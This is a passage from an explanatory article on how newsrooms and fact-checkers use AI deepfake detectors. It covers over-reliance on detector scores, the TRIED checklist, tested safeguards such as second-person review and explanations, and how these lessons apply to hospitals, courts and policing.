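Newsrooms also get lopsided feedback on their mistakes. Readers and rivals will often point out a fake that a newsroom has published, but the newsroom may never find out that it rejected genuine footage because a detector flagged it. A reviewer who learns only from the errors other people point out will tend to become more suspicious, even if false positives are the bigger problem. To correct for this, someone has to go back to rejected items a few weeks later and look for new evidence.

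Gaube and colleagues distinguish between checking single results as they arrive and studying many results together to find patterns. For the second, a newsroom would record the reviewer's first impression, the detector's result, the final decision and, once known, the correct answer. It could then work out how often staff accepted correct results that contradicted their first impressions, and how often they accepted wrong ones.

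Measuring how often a reviewer gives in to a mistaken detector would be slow. At the rates Berger and colleagues found, 300 checks would include about 39 in which the detector wrongly contradicted the reviewer. If the reviewer gave in on eight of those, the true rate of giving in could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 36%. A small organisation would probably have to pool its records with others, and it would have to learn the truth about nearly every item.

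### What do fact-checkers ask of the tools?

Fact-checkers mostly want a result they can check and explain to readers. *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025) draws on interviews with ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents, conducted in June and July 2024. Several didn't understand the confidence scores their tools returned. One, in Poland, asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another said that a bare percentage made them more sceptical, but that a reason for the doubt, such as an unreliable source, would be extremely useful.

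They also wanted to see which part of a file had led to the result. A tool that points to a one-second stretch where the lips move wrongly gives the fact-checker something to examine and show to readers. Seven wanted to know where a tool came from, and especially what data its developers had trained it on, so they could judge, for instance, whether it would work on African accents. Few wanted the full technical account. A trainer in the United States had followed one tool's link to a 20-page paper on deep learning and doubted that any journalist would understand it.

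Some of these wishes conflict. All ten stressed that readers should be able to trace and repeat a check, and one avoided paid AI-recognition tools altogether for that reason. Yet the free research detectors in earlier tests often did much worse than the best commercial ones. A newsroom that insists on tools its readers can use may therefore publish a wrong result, even if readers can easily repeat the check.

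The interviews also hint at over-reliance. An Indian fact-checker described being about 50% sure that something was AI-generated and growing more confident when the tool also flagged it. That is sensible if the tool is accurate on such material, but the percentage it displays doesn't show whether it is.

WITNESS turned similar complaints into a checklist for developers and policymakers called TRIED, short for Truly Innovative and Effective AI Detection. anlen and Wojciak drew it up from cases that the Force handled between March 2023 and April 2025, and from interviews with fact-checkers and forensic experts. It has six elements:

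| Element | What it asks of a detector |
|---|---|
| Real-world material | It should cope with compressed, noisy and low-resolution files |
| Transparency and explanation | It should state its limits, and show where in a file the manipulation occurs |
| Access | The people it is meant for should be able to afford it and use it |
| Fairness | Developers should consider different groups and languages when they build and distribute it |
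| Durability | Developers should keep it working as generators change |
| Fit with wider verification | It should add to other checks and not pose as the final answer |

The first two elements most directly affect whether a reviewer can catch a mistake. anlen and Wojciak give the example of a suspected AI video that appeared to show the Philippine president taking cocaine. The copy was so poor that detectors were ineffective. A tool that met the checklist would warn the user about the file's poor quality.

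TRIED is a recommendation, and anlen and Wojciak didn't compare decisions made using tools that meet its checklist with those made using tools that don't. They acknowledge that its elements can conflict, because a detailed explanation of what exposed a fake could help somebody make a better one.

### Which safeguards have researchers tested?

| Safeguard | Tested or only recommended? | Result so far |
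|---|---|---|
| A second person judges without seeing the score | Tested on existing data from other settings | More accurate overall, but less accurate when the AI is wrong |
| Explanations of the result | Tested, including on a few journalists | Mixed |
| Feedback on who was right | Tested on the public, without a detector | Small gains on videos seen before |
| Simulation training | Small pilot | Workable, with no measured effect on newsroom decisions |
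| Written records | Only recommended | – |
| Careful wording for uncertain results | Only recommended | – |

Human review can be more accurate when people judge a case before seeing the detector's score. In what Berger and colleagues call a hybrid confirmation tree, one person and the AI judge a case separately. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. Across ten datasets, this was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, and it needed the second person in roughly a fifth to a half of cases.

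Berger and colleagues simulated this procedure by computer, pairing answers that people had already given without AI. In the deepfake data, the people who received AI advice had also judged each video before seeing that advice. The improvement therefore came from having a new person settle the disagreement. Asking reporters to note a first impression is not the safeguard that the study tested.

The procedure can also reduce accuracy. It was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong, because the second person often made the same mistake. If those differences held elsewhere, the procedure would be more accurate than advice only where the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. The flags in the inbox example are right only 47% of the time. A newsroom could improve on the experiment by having the second person look for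 new evidence, which the participants could not do.

**Explanations.** The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations did not significantly affect how well people and AI worked together. Their 2026 analysis linked explanations to larger gains over people working alone, but this was only a correlation, and the AI was generative. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations made members of the public more likely to rely on wrong predictions about news stories. In a test by Schmitt and colleagues, journalists were no more accurate with explanations than without.

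These studies don't rule out that the kind of explanation fact-checkers ask for could help. A highlighted passage or a fluent paragraph may only make a result seem better, but if an explanation points to a particular frame, a reviewer can check whether that frame supports the result. Only three of Warren's ten interviewees raised faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its result. Faithfulness deserves more attention, because chatbots asked where a photograph was taken have cited clues that weren't in it.

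The journalists in "Dungeons & Deepfakes" found the game engaging, and its researchers suggested using it for training, according to the University of Mississippi. Sohrawardi has since built an interactive version with AI-generated scenarios. In a small pilot, the approach proved workable but needed refinement. The next step would be to train some reporters and not others, then compare how both groups respond to a detector that is sometimes wrong. The test should include authentic footage, because training only on fakes could teach reporters to doubt everything.

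Written records let a newsroom show exactly what it asked a tool, and let a colleague repeat the check. The Intercept could not supply the exact question its reporters had asked Gemini. Whether keeping records improves the first decision is an open question, and a form that staff fill in afterwards to justify a verdict probably wouldn't improve it.

**Wording for uncertain results.** Some organisations prefer a verdict of a sentence or more to a fixed label, because it can specify which part of a claim is false. When they could not find enough evidence to settle a claim, three of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed had been forced to abandon it, while others published what they knew and said the claim was unproven. A useful verdict might read, "Two detectors flagged this recording, but we found no other sign that it is fake and could not reach anyone who was present." Researchers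 could test such wording by asking readers and editors what they believe after reading it.

### What carries over to hospitals, courts and the police?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, so the same questions arise well beyond journalism. When any classifier looks for something rare, most of its flags may be false, a reviewer who sees only flagged cases can't find the missed ones, and a second opinion adds little if it relies on the same evidence.

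The option to wait carries over much less well. Let *A* again be the harm from treating authentic footage as fake, *B* the harm from treating a fake as authentic, and *P* the chance that it is fake. If further checking would settle the question and the delay does harm *W*, waiting is the least harmful choice when

*W*/*B* < *P* < 1 − *W*/*A*

Suppose publishing a fake and rejecting real material would do equal harm, and a delay would do a tenth as much. The newsroom should wait whenever the chance of a fake is between 10% and 90%. If a delay does four-tenths as much harm, that range shrinks to 40% to 60%. If it does at least half as much harm, waiting is never better than deciding immediately.

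Delaying or withholding a conclusion often does more harm in hospitals than in newsrooms. Gaube and colleagues use the example of software that marks possible bleeding in a brain scan. A radiologist can't set the patient aside for a day, as an editor can with a video, or decline to reach a conclusion. A judge deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial faces a similar constraint, because postponing the decision may keep that person in jail. The quality of the tool and the skill of the person on duty matter more in such settings because there is less opportunity to make up for a weakness in either.

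Police work is closer to verification, because an officer with a face recognition match can usually look for other evidence before making an arrest, just as an investigator should before publishing a name. Detroit police didn't do this in the first known US arrest caused by a faulty match. Green describes the match as clearly incorrect.

Fact-checkers can also publish their evidence, which lets outsiders catch mistakes. If they misread a shadow, someone who knows the street may correct them within the hour. Child-welfare and medical decisions are mostly confidential, so the organisations that make them need to arrange outside checks, some of which newsrooms get just by publishing.

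Findings from other fields also need care when applied to newsrooms. About 85% of the results in the 2024 analysis came from tasks in which people picked from a fixed set of answers. Few editors are so restricted, so the experiments may understate what journalists can do when they can also call people to check. But people who make fakes can change their methods to get past detectors, while tumours don't change to evade diagnostic software, so a hospital may be able to rely on a measurement of a tool's accuracy for longer than a newsroom can.
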